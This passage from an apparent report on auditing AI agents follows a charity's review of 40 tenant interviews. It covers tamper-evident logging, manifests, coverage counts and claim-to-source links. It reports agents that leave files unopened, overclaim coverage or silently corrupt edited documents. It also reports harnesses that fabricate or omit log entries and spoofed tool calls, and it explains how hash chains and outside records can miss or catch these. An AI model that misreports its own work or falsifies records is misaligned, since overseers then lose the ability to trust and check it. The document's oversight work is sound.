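The time should come from the harness's clock, and the actor field separates the main agent from its subagents. The arguments matter as much as the tool's name, because 26 entries containing only "read_file" would show how many times the agent read a file but not which files it read.

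The two long values are hashes, which act as fingerprints for text. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second text with the same string. The first hash covers the whole file, so the researcher can later check whether the agent had the current version of the transcript. The second covers the text that the harness passed to the model. The two differ here because the subagent requested only 120 lines. They can also differ when the agent requests the whole file, because many harnesses shorten long results.

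The last field gives the location of that exact text. OverclaimBench's measure of a "touched" file can't be applied without it, because the measure depends on the lines the model received. The harness should also log each context compaction, in which it replaces earlier text in the context window with a shorter summary to free space. Otherwise, readers of the log would assume that the model still had transcript 8 in its context when it wrote the report, although only a two-line summary might have been left.

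Whether these fields are enough depends on what people will want to find out. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach about an action:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the protection on the record itself. Each part of the verdict needs a property of the record, which gives them five dimensions of auditability:

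| Dimension | Main measures | Example from the tenants' case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the required fields that survive for each | Which file and which lines the agent read |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the phases of a run, such as retries and approvals, that the record covers | Whether the agent tried a file again after an error |
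| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record | Whether the agent read every transcript in full, as instructed |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain from the user to the tool | Which subagent read transcript 8, and who started it |
| Evidence integrity | Strength of the protection against later changes | Whether someone could have edited the line numbers |

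The third dimension comes with a small theorem. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, whether the agent complied is undecidable, however many other events the log holds. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it is a useful warning to anyone designing a log. If the entry above had no line numbers and no stored text, nobody could tell from the log whether the agent had read transcript 8 in full. A log designer should therefore write the rules first and derive the fields from them.

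Nian and colleagues argue informally that an audit needs all five dimensions and no others. They have not yet measured all five on one deployed system, and they don't say what score is good enough.

### Joining the records of subagents

Each subagent has its own context window and often its own log file. The harness gives every entry the same run identifier and records which step started each subagent, so that the files can be combined. In the example, step 12 is the main agent's request to start subagent 2. A reader can follow that link upwards to find which agent started a subagent, or downwards to add up what all the subagents read.

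These links are easy to lose. The runtime monitor that Nian and colleagues describe records which component carried out an action and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation above it. In the case Zhao and colleagues constructed, one email has no identifier connecting it to other records, and the server's log for that hour is gone, so an auditor cannot tell whether anyone had authorised the email.

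Two existing standards can represent such events, so a designer need not invent field names. One is OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software teams use to monitor their systems. Its basic unit is the span, which records a single operation with its start, end, identifier and usually the identifier of the operation that contains it. The tenants' run would be one span, subagent 2 a span inside it, and the opening of transcript 8 a span inside that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. The conventions still have "Development" status, so names may change, but commercial products already use them. According to Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, Claude Code can emit its records in this format with a conversation identifier and the name of each tool.

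OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the text given to the model an opt-in field. This protects private data by default, but a standard trace can then show that the agent opened a transcript without showing what text the model received. Anyone who needs to measure how much of the user's material the model received has to turn the field on.

The other standard is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 to describe where data comes from. It describes entities (such as files), activities (such as a reading step) and agents (the people or software responsible for an activity), and connects them with named relations. For the entry above, the reading step "used" transcript 8, the step "was associated with" subagent 2, and subagent 2 "acted on behalf of" the main agent. PROV's "used" is close to Wang and colleagues' weak sense of the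 word, in which a step merely received the text. PROV also allows an entity that no activity used, so the record can include the fourteen unopened transcripts. OpenTelemetry has no obvious place for them, because a span describes something that happened. OpenTelemetry suits the live log, which the harness or a later program can translate into PROV when someone needs to trace a document through the run.

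### Detecting later changes

An ordinary log is a file, and whoever controls the file can edit it. The standard defence is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *VCT* (2026), a system for recording conversations with language models, credits an early scheme of this kind to the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey. In Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian's *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the prototype computes each hash as follows:

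own hash = SHA-256(entry + previous hash)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". Here is a chain of three entries, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcript 7, lines 1–580 | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Read transcript 8, lines 1–120 | 3fa1 | 9c02 |
| 3 | Searched all files for "months" | 9c02 | e57b |

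Suppose someone later changes "1–120" to "1–640" in entry 2 to make it look as if the agent read transcript 8 to the end. A checking program recomputes every hash in the chain. For entry 2 it gets 71d8 instead of 9c02 and reports a mismatch. If the forger also replaces 9c02 with 71d8, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists 9c02 as the previous entry's hash. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch at entry 3, because the entry before it would then have the hash 3fa1.

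A forger can recompute entry 3 as well, and the whole chain then verifies, but with a different final hash. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

Logging software can sign each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who breaks into the log but doesn't have the secret key cannot produce entries that pass this check. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest for protection (level 3), above hash-chained (2), append-only (1) and unprotected logs (0). But the organisation that runs the agent normally holds the key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

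The remedy is to give a copy of the latest hash to someone the operator does not control. If the researcher has e57b in her inbox, the operator cannot replace the three entries without producing a final hash that differs from hers. The harness could print the hash at the end of every report. Other options are a public timestamping service, an independent witness who signs the hash, or a public ledger such as a blockchain. Entries written after the last outside copy are not protected, so on a long run the harness should send a new hash at regular intervals.

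Many systems still require users to trust whoever keeps the log. AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud, publishes digests that let customers check their logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that customers still have to trust Amazon, which fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. *Janus* (2026) describes a system in which an action takes effect only after its record exists, so a crash cannot leave an action unrecorded. The paper says the system cannot detect a compromised logger. It names outside witnesses and public anchoring as the known answers but implements neither.

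When there are subagents, the log has branches, and an outside copy of only the main agent's last hash would leave a subagent's entries unprotected. *VCT* solves the same problem for conversations that split by storing the parent's hash in each entry and committing a final hash for every branch.

### Entries that were missing or false from the start

All these methods protect what the logger wrote, whether or not it was true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring agent records on a blockchain. It likewise states that an anchor can prove that a record existed and has not changed, but not that it is truthful.

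Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records during its runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, but the chain still verified in all 28.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no improvement to a log's tamper-proofing can make up for an action left out of the log. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and a third without, and leaves the third out of its log. The log, hashes, signatures and any outside copy would be identical if the agent had sent only the first two. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never safely confirm that every email had permission. Disproving that claim is easier, because one well-documented exception is enough.

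Both kinds of failure have occurred. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a researcher reported in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without the customer's audit log showing it, and Microsoft fixed the gap that August without notifying customers. The Hugging Face transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, all of them small in scale according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Those calls were false from the start, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged.

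Careful reading does not help much in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues took 115 records, made a copy of each with one careful alteration, and asked readers whether each record had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Three people also judged each copy, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones.

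Keeping a second record did work. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program outside the harness that copied everything passing between the harness and the model and recorded every process started and every file changed. Software then compared the two records in both directions. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside record, and had fabricated or changed anything that appeared only in its own log. On 84 runs for which all the rules were fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the clean records. An earlier test on five record formats found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exceptions named beforehand. Dai and colleagues reduced this to one only by adding exceptions after reading the records. Setting up such a comparison for a new harness will probably require a similar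 period of adjustment.

The outside program can also fail to expose a false log. If the harness shows the model a false test result and logs the same result, its log will match the outside program's record. Dai and colleagues constructed such a case and detected it only because the outside program had also logged how the test process ended. They also assume that whoever runs the outside program is honest. If that operator is under suspicion, the model provider may have another copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the outside record byte for byte. The study covered only five harnesses, and all of these runs lasted seven minutes or less.

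The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes that an agent may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, which makes sense when the worry is a forbidden email. In the tenants' case, an operator who wants the review to look thorough would instead gain by adding entries for files the agent never opened. The strongest evidence available against such entries is the copy of the traffic between harness and model. If the log contains an entry for reading transcript 33 but no text from transcript 33 went to the model, the entry is false.

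### Time and storage

Logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, measured over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 23.1 milliseconds for the slowest 1%. At the median, 200 tool calls would add less than two seconds to a run, while a single model response typically takes between one and 30 seconds. The figures come from Aegis, a tool built by some of the same researchers. Aegis checks every call against a set of rules before allowing it, and the delay includes that check, so logging alone should take less time. Nobody outside the group has repeated the measurement.

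The storage a log needs depends on how much text it keeps. In the 84 runs by Dai and colleagues and a further set with two more harnesses, the outside record needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. It actually took up 2.78 times their size, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step and the program kept each version. Forty interviews contain little text, so the charity would need little storage at either ratio. An operator with millions of runs could store each distinct text once and refer to it by its hash in the log entries.

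### Private data and visible gaps

The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. The log already holds a second copy of what the tenants said about their homes, their health and their landlords, and an independent record outside the harness adds a third. Ojewale and colleagues leave confidentiality out of scope for their prototype, but note that a sensitive log would also need access controls and encryption. Zhao and colleagues advise limiting the independent record to the fields that the auditor's rule requires. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, but do not resolve the conflict.

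A detailed log can also create legal work. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, published by Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, reports that its author tested the repaired log and found that it now lists the files Copilot consulted. The article also cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows an assistant opened certain files while preparing an answer, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if the assistant looked at them only briefly.

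Suppose one of the tenants withdraws her consent and the charity has to delete her interview. If the log contained her words, deleting the entry would break the hash chain, and an outsider couldn't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. The entry for transcript 8 avoids this by holding only the text's fingerprint and location. The charity can delete the stored text without changing the entry, so the chain still verifies. A new entry at the end of the log then records who removed the text, when and why. A later reader can see that the agent received 120 lines of transcript 8 and that those lines are no longer available.

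A fingerprint of a short or predictable text can reveal the text, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. The harness should therefore add a long random value to each text before computing the fingerprint, store the value with the text, and delete both together. File names also need care, because a path containing the tenant's surname would survive the deletion. The charity must also delete every other copy of the text, including the one in the outside record and any kept by the model provider.

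The reader of a redacted log still has to take the stated reason on trust. METR had this problem with its report on the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators put paraphrased passages in curly brackets and replaced part of one agent's name with a visible placeholder. Because they had seen the unredacted transcripts, they could also state on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The charity could likewise ask someone independent to compare the log with the full text before deleting that text, because afterwards nobody can check claims in the charity's report that depend on the deleted interview.

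## Accounting for every item the user supplied

A reliable log shows which files the agent opened, but not what happened to the others. A file can be dropped at several points between the charity researcher's folder and the finished report, and readers can rarely tell from the report where that happened.

Miryala (2026), in *AI Awareness for File-Based Work*, describes a user who gave Google's Gemini a table of 518 records and expected the total of one column, 3,672,638. The model returned a polished, generic answer without the total. When the user objected, its reply contained an apology and a statement that it had not used the file properly. That reply is almost the only evidence about the cause, and it is weak. The upload may have failed, the software may have passed on the wrong file, or the model may have received every row and failed to use them. These faults need different fixes, and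 the user could have told them apart only with a record of what happened to the file at each stage.

Such a record starts with the manifest, the fixed list of supplied items. For the researcher's folder, it has 40 lines, each with an identifier, a filename, a size and a hash. She or the harness should make it from the folder before the upload. If the harness makes it afterwards from the files that arrived, a rejected file will be missing from both the manifest and the log, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

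### Where an item can drop out

**Upload.** Services limit what users can upload. Google's NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about a set of documents, allows up to 50 sources per notebook unless the user upgrades, and it will not import a source of more than 500,000 words, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. The New School's *NotebookLM FAQs & Troubleshooting* adds that copy-protected PDFs also fail to import. Forty interviews fit within these limits, but sixty would not. The harness should write an upload entry for every line of the manifest, with the outcome and the reason for any refusal.

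**Conversion to text.** Software usually has to extract a file's text before a model can work with it, and it may extract only part. Google's *Document understanding*, a page for developers who use Gemini, warns that the model sees files other than PDFs as plain text, without charts or formatting. Lojo's *AI Document Summaries*, citing Google's documentation, reports that Gemini reads only the first sheet of a workbook and gets a Word file's text and embedded images but not its page layout. The rules also differ between Google products. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* states that the notebook tool reads several tabs of a Google Sheet but leaves out footnotes and comments in Google files.

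If the charity kept its repair dates on the second sheet of a workbook, the model might never receive them, even though the log would show a successful conversion. The conversion entry therefore needs to include how many parts the software found in the file and how many it converted, such as five sheets found and one converted. A scanned interview can look readable to a person but contain no text that software can extract, so its entry would show twelve pages and zero characters.

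When there is too much material to give the model whole, many systems use retrieval. They split the material into passages, score each passage against the question and give the model only the best matches. The New School describes NotebookLM as working this way when a notebook has many sources. A tenant's answer that "we had no boiler all winter" may score poorly against a question about months of waiting, in which case the model never receives it. The retrieval entry should list the question, every item the search covered, the passages it returned and the cut-off. If it lists only the returned passages, nobody can tell later whether the search ranked transcript 33 too low or never included it.

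An agent with file tools often starts from a list of filenames and chooses which to open. On OverclaimBench, agents left at least one file unopened in about two thirds of runs. An ordinary log doesn't record unopened files, so the harness has to add them. At the end of the run, it can compare the log with the manifest and write a "not opened" entry for every file the agent never opened.

**Reading in full.** The agent may request only some of the lines, or the harness may cut off a long result. The read entry exposes this if it gives both the lines that the harness returned and the length of the file. Adding up the lengths of several reads can overstate how much the agent read, because the reads may overlap. It is better to count distinct lines:

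depth = distinct lines that reached a model / all lines in the item

Suppose a subagent reads lines 1 to 120 of transcript 8 and the main agent later reads lines 81 to 200. Together they have read 200 of its 640 lines, so the depth is 31%. Adding the two reads would count lines 81 to 120 twice, giving 240 lines and a depth of 38%.

Context compaction can remove text the model has read from its context window before it writes the report. *Editing as Language* (2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own context. The agent dropped four outdated readings of one function and four confirmations of its own edits. It also shortened four search results to one-line references that kept the file path and line numbers. These changes reduced its context from 41,100 to 29,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent could still use the references to find the original passages, whereas a summary such as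 "most tenants complain about damp" would not let an agent find the individual interviews behind it.

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted parts of coding agents' histories while the agents worked. The agents fetched the deleted content again, but reread the retained content no more often than usual. An agent that finishes its task after a deletion may have fetched the deleted text again, so finishing doesn't show that it could do without that text. The compaction entry should name the items whose text left the context window and store whatever replaced it. A reader of the log can then check whether the agent opened those items again before it wrote the report.

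**Use and citation.** Finally, the model may have a passage in its context and write nothing about it. On OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about one in six of the planted defects even when every relevant line had reached the model. The harness can find such omissions by extracting the citations from the final report and matching each one to a line of the manifest. An item logged as read but not cited may still have influenced the report, and only further tests can show whether it did.

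### Counting the forty transcripts

Suppose the researcher runs the agent again on the same folder, this time with a harness that keeps a manifest. The agent makes different choices, so the numbers differ from those of the first run. Two of the transcripts are scans that the software cannot convert. The agent never opens eight others, reads another eight in part, and reads 22 in full. The report ends with the line "14 sources cited".

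| How far the transcript got | Cited | Uncited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion failed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Converted but never opened | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Read in part | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Read in full | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The agent left 26 transcripts uncited. It could not read two, which were scans, and it did not open another eight. It read six only in part and ten in full. The researcher can have the scans typed up or run them through text recognition, and she can send the agent back to open the eight it skipped and finish the six it started. The ten it read in full may have added nothing new, so she might check two or three of them herself. She could do none of this from the line "14 sources cited", which doesn't mention the other 26.

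Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a definition that explains what is wrong with the citation count. They call evidence sufficient for a claim if any two runs that leave the same evidence also agree on whether the claim is true:

evidence(run 1) = evidence(run 2) ⇒ claim(run 1) = claim(run 2)

One agent might open all 40 transcripts and cite 14, while another might open only the 14 it cites. Both cite 14 sources, but only the first opened every transcript. The citation count is therefore not enough to support any claim about coverage, even if every citation is accurate.

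The table works because of a simple rule: every item on the manifest has exactly one final status, and the numbers for all statuses add up to the length of the manifest. Here there are six statuses, because the agent may or may not cite a transcript that it has read in part or in full:

2 + 8 + 6 + 10 + 2 + 12 = 40

To apply the rule, the harness needs an order of precedence, and the natural choice is the furthest stage an item reached. A transcript that one subagent skimmed and another read to the end then counts as read in full. Compaction needs a separate mark, since an item can be read in full and still be absent from the context when the agent writes. The harness should also check the statuses item by item, because the total would still be 40 if it listed transcript 12 twice and omitted transcript 19.

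Some files have several parts, any of which can be lost separately. If the software converts only one sheet of a five-sheet workbook, no single status for the workbook is accurate. The manifest should list each sheet and each email attachment as a separate item.

### When a record is missing

The count assumes that the log is complete. If the log has no entry for transcript 19, the agent may never have opened that file, or someone may have lost or removed the entry. The researcher should distinguish between these two possibilities.

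ClaimReceipt can detect a missing record. Zhu and Chang built it for experiments in which AI agents buy and sell hotel bookings. Before an experiment starts, the operator signs a manifest of every planned transaction, and the system then issues a ticket for each one. When a transaction ends, the system produces a signed receipt, whether or not the buyer accepted the offer, and a hash chain links the receipts. A verifier compares the receipts with the manifest and marks each claim as pass, invalid or inconclusive.

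In their main test of coverage, Zhu and Chang planned 30 transactions, with 15 buyer profiles under two conditions each. Outside timestamping services registered the manifest before any transaction began, five milliseconds ahead of the first ticket. All 30 transactions ended with a receipt, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones, and the coverage check passed. Zhu and Chang then withheld the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, so a check of the chain alone would have found no problem. The verifier found that one planned transaction had no receipt and returned "INCONCLUSIVE_COVERAGE". It also withdrew its approval of the accounts and of any descriptive summary of the results, but it still confirmed that the two conditions had followed the same protocol, which did not depend on the missing receipt.

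In another test, they supplied all 30 receipts but withheld the buyers' private valuations. The coverage check passed this time, but the claims about prices and profits became inconclusive. A set of records can therefore be complete but lack the details needed to check the results, or have those details but be incomplete.

The same design would suit the tenants' case. The harness would have to produce 40 final entries for the researcher, including one for each transcript the agent did not open. If there were only 39, she would know that the record had a gap, and she would not have to guess whether a missing entry for transcript 19 meant that nobody had read it. In Zhu and Chang's test, the extra work added only 0.021% to the time the model took and 9.9 kilobytes per transaction, which would come to about 400 kilobytes for 40 transcripts.

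Zhu and Chang acknowledge that a dishonest operator could leave transactions off the manifest, and that no receipt system can detect a transaction that never reached it. In their prototype, one operator held all the keys. The charity has an advantage because its researcher has the folder and can write the manifest herself. The evidence is also limited, since the coverage test used 30 simulated sales and one small model, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for document reviews.

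Zhu and Chang also tested whether an outsider would interpret their rules as they did. They had a language model apply the written specification to eleven faulty records, and its answers matched the verifier's on three. They treat this result as exploratory because the planned version of the test had failed and they changed the procedure afterwards. But a charity or a software company that defines "read in part" could easily run the same check by giving a colleague the definition and a few logs, then comparing the statuses.

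### When leaving material out is right

A count of unopened files can make a sensible agent look careless. People supply files that have nothing to do with the task, and reading them costs money and may do harm. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the harm by giving models a series of editing tasks in which the document came with related files that the task did not need. Without those files, GPT 5.4 preserved 77.8% of the document after 20 edits, up from 71.5%, and the other three models tested this way improved by between 3 and 8 points. A simple coverage score would have penalised the models that had tools and could choose what to open, because they read only 7% to 22% of the irrelevant files.

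The researcher needs a way to distinguish a justified exclusion from a silent discard. Systematic reviewers, who try to find and assess all the research on a question, have had such a method for years. Their reporting guideline, PRISMA, includes a flow diagram. The 2020 version starts with the number of records the reviewers found and subtracts those they removed before screening, such as duplicates. It then shows how many records they screened, usually by title and abstract, and how many of those they excluded. It also shows how many full reports they tried to obtain, how many they could not obtain, and how many they assessed, with a count for each reason they excluded a report after assessing it. Under PRISMA, reviewers who use automation tools for screening should also state how many records the tools excluded and how many a person excluded.

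In the PRISMA diagram, the two scanned transcripts correspond to reports that reviewers could not obtain. The eight unopened ones do not fit anywhere because nobody screened them, so the totals would not add up if an agent filled in the diagram honestly. PRISMA also asks reviewers to cite every study they include, even one that contributed little. An agent could likewise list every transcript it relied on in an appendix, so that readers could tell the interviews it took into account without quoting from the ones it set aside.

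Reviewers set their criteria before they screen, and this matters even more for an agent, which can produce a plausible reason for anything afterwards. The harness should require a reason when the agent sets an item aside, and it can then check some reasons against the log. If the agent skips a file as an exact copy of another, the two hashes must match. If it sets aside transcript 21 because the tenant did not mention repairs, the log must show that it read or at least searched the whole interview, because if it never opened the file, it was guessing from the filename.

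Suppose the researcher asked only about council homes, and a list in the folder shows that three of the eight unopened transcripts come from private tenants. She can confirm those three exclusions in a minute. The other five have no recorded reason for being left out, and this should be stated plainly next to their file numbers in the final account.

Without such a line, the gap can carry over into later work. *DoGBench* tested whether agents could tell when a software change needed new user documentation. Some agents searched the existing pages, found nothing on the feature and concluded that its absence was deliberate. But a search returns the same empty result whether the writers left a topic out on purpose or forgot it. Similarly, a colleague who finds no row for transcript 33 in the agent's summary table may assume that this tenant had no complaints.

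### When a high count hides shallow reading

An agent could score well on every count and still do poor work. If the harness counts opened files, the easiest way to reach 100% is to open each file and read one line. OverclaimBench therefore measures how many lines the agent reads as well as how many files it opens. But an agent can also meet a line count by printing every file to its context window in a single command and then ignoring most of them.

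Depth in this sense still measures only how much of the material reached the agent. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), which designs signed receipts for messages between agents, states that a valid receipt does not establish that anyone read or understood the message. Similarly, a log entry showing that an agent read a full transcript does not establish that the agent understood it.

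The researcher can get closer to what she wants by asking the agent to do a small task for each item. The agent could fill in a table with one row per transcript, giving the waiting time, a short quotation and its line number. The harness could then check that each quotation appears where the agent says it does. An agent could still take every quotation from the first page, but the researcher could notice this from the line numbers, for example if most were below 50 in interviews of 600 lines.

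She can also test the agent on material she already knows. Lojo advises organisations to try a document tool on a few files with known answers, including deliberately difficult ones such as scans, crowded tables and reports whose conclusion depends on an appendix. The charity could add an invented interview with an unusual complaint near the end and check whether the report mentions it. OverclaimBench plants defects in the same way on a larger scale. The test shows how the agent generally handles such a folder, but not whether it read transcript 19 with the same care.

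### Loss inside edited documents

So far the agent has only read the transcripts. If the charity asks it to edit them, for example to remove names and put all the interviews in the same format, the agent can return every file and the counts in the manifest can match, even if it has mistakenly changed "eleven weeks" to "one week" in one of them.

Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 to measure this kind of loss. It has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The difficulty in testing edits is that someone normally has to prepare a correct version for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each instruction with its reverse. For instance, a model first splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and in a new session it merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect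 model would recover the original ledger. The score is the similarity between the original and the recovered version after k edits, or k/2 round trips:

score(k) = similarity(original, version after k/2 round trips)

The similarity function depends on the type of document. For a recipe, ingredients make up 40% of the score, steps 40% and tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it. Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips with each of 19 models. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the whole edited document each time. Four models also ran in a simple harness with tools for files and code.

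| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | – |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | – |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | – |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the 19 models together lost about half. Most of the loss came from a few round trips in which the score fell by 10 points or more. Many others left the document nearly intact, so a user who finds one or two edits clean has learned little about the next one. Longer documents fared worse. After 20 edits with GPT 5.4, 1,000-token documents scored 91.4 and 10,000-token ones scored 59.9. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

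Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting the ingredients in a recipe will show a reader that one is missing, but not that a quantity has changed. As models improve, counting will therefore miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

These percentages should be read with some caution. The newest models in the study date from March 2026. The scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the previous 16 months, so later models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 may do considerably better. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems add checks that the simple harness lacked. IBM, which sells a platform for building agents, makes the same point and suggests giving an agent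 only the part of a document it has to change. That advice fits the results on document length, but neither company reports rerunning the benchmark with a better harness.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) found related faults in three commercial products, including OpenAI's Codex. It tested them on 170 tasks with spreadsheets, slides and text documents, and specified for each task what had to change and what had to stay the same. On the 50 hardest tasks, the products returned readable files in at least 92% of cases, but none of the results met all the requirements. In a contract, one product changed the payment deadline as asked but also dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice. In eight simple spreadsheet tasks, Codex made the right edit, but a hidden worksheet became visible. Software made these judgements and no person has systematically checked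 them, so some of the failures may be acceptable edits that overly strict rules rejected.

In ordinary use the charity wants to keep the edited version, so it can't ask for a round trip, but it can compare that version directly with the original. *ACE* (2026), a system that edits slides, makes this comparison simple by giving every element a permanent identifier. An identifier found only in the original marks a deleted element, one found only in the new version marks an added element, and one found in both marks an element that was kept but may have changed. The charity could number every question and answer in the transcripts before the agent starts. The comparison will then list answer 48 of transcript 12 if it is missing afterwards or differs in anything other than a name.

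The comparison shows every change but not which changes the researcher wanted. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) measures the share of the original text that survives word for word, and cautions that a good revision may rewrite much of a document. A low share is harmless if she asked for a plain-language version, but alarming if she only asked the agent to remove names. She should write down beforehand what the agent may change, as Wu and Wu did, so that software can filter out the permitted changes and she only has to read the rest.

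Software that reads the files directly is better suited to this than a model that works from screenshots. In *DocOps* (2026), an automatic checker caught 174 of 180 errors deliberately added to documents. *WordInferBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of two versions of a Word document and a checklist of 81 properties, such as font and line spacing. The model found only about a third of the differences, though those it reported were generally real. Any comparison also requires an untouched original, so the agent should save edited files to a new folder. The researcher can then use the hashes in the manifest to confirm that the originals have not changed.

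## Linking each claim to its source

The manifest shows the charity researcher that the agent read transcript 7 in full, but not whether the sentence citing it is faithful to what the tenant said. To check that, she needs a link from each claim to the passage it is based on, and a way to find links where the passage doesn't support the claim.

### Splitting the report into claims

Suppose the report includes the sentence "Most tenants waited more than three months for a repair, and one withheld rent in protest [7, 12]." The tenant in transcript 12 did withhold rent, but two interviews cannot show what most tenants experienced. Marking the whole sentence as supported or unsupported would therefore be wrong about one of its two claims.

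*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search products, used a language model to split each answer into statements. The model also marked statements that did not bear on the question, such as "That's a great question!", so that they would not count as unsupported. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept whole sentences, because research agents usually attach citations to sentences, and first checked whether each sentence needed a citation. Finer splitting exposes more half-supported sentences but takes more work, since *DeepTRACE* had to make about 80,000 comparisons to check every statement against every source.

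Splitting errors can also make the citations look worse than they are. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test of agents on open biomedical questions, about 11% of the extracted claims were at first only fragments of references. The model that judged them had no claim to assess and marked them as unsupported, so Jeong had to extract and judge them again. A claim must also make sense on its own. No one can check "She waited eleven weeks" until it specifies the tenant and the repair.

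### How precise the link should be

A link to a whole document leaves the researcher to search 600 lines for the answer. A link to lines 210 to 214 of transcript 12 takes her straight to it, but a short passage can mislead. In line 215, for example, the tenant might say that she is only repeating what a neighbour told her. Hirsch and colleagues tested for this problem by checking extracted passages against the full documents. In two research systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the passages lacked necessary context. The link should open the transcript at the passage instead of showing the passage alone.

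A link for a number should point to an even more specific place, because the same number can appear in many places. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers written by AI agents and found one reported result, 0.1000, in 24 places in the agent's files. The closest match was an unrelated configuration setting. If the charity keeps repair dates in a workbook, a link to a date should give the file, sheet, row and column.

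Some claims have no source passage because the agent calculated them. If a script counted 27 tenants with damp, the link should lead to the log entry for that script, and from there to the rows it counted. With only the log entry, the researcher can confirm that the script printed "27" but not that it counted the right rows.

### Citing while writing

Most AI search products retrieve some sources, put them in the context window with the question, and have the model write an answer with citation markers. The markers add almost nothing to the cost of the answer. But the model may take a claim from one source, or from memory, and cite a different source. In one of Jeong's examples, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, which was roughly correct, and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave led to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

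Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to write a fuller record with every sentence. Each record names the tool call that supplied the evidence, the piece of evidence itself, and one of three labels for how the sentence relates to it:

| Label | How the sentence relates to the evidence | Example from the tenants' case |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Reuses it directly | "Eleven weeks with no heating", copied from line 212 |
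| Compression | Condenses it faithfully | "She complained several times before anyone came", from three long answers |
| Inference | Derives something it does not state | "She waited 77 days", calculated from two dates |

A reader can use the label to decide how to check the sentence. Software can search for a quotation, someone has to read the passage behind a compression, and checking an inference means redoing the reasoning.

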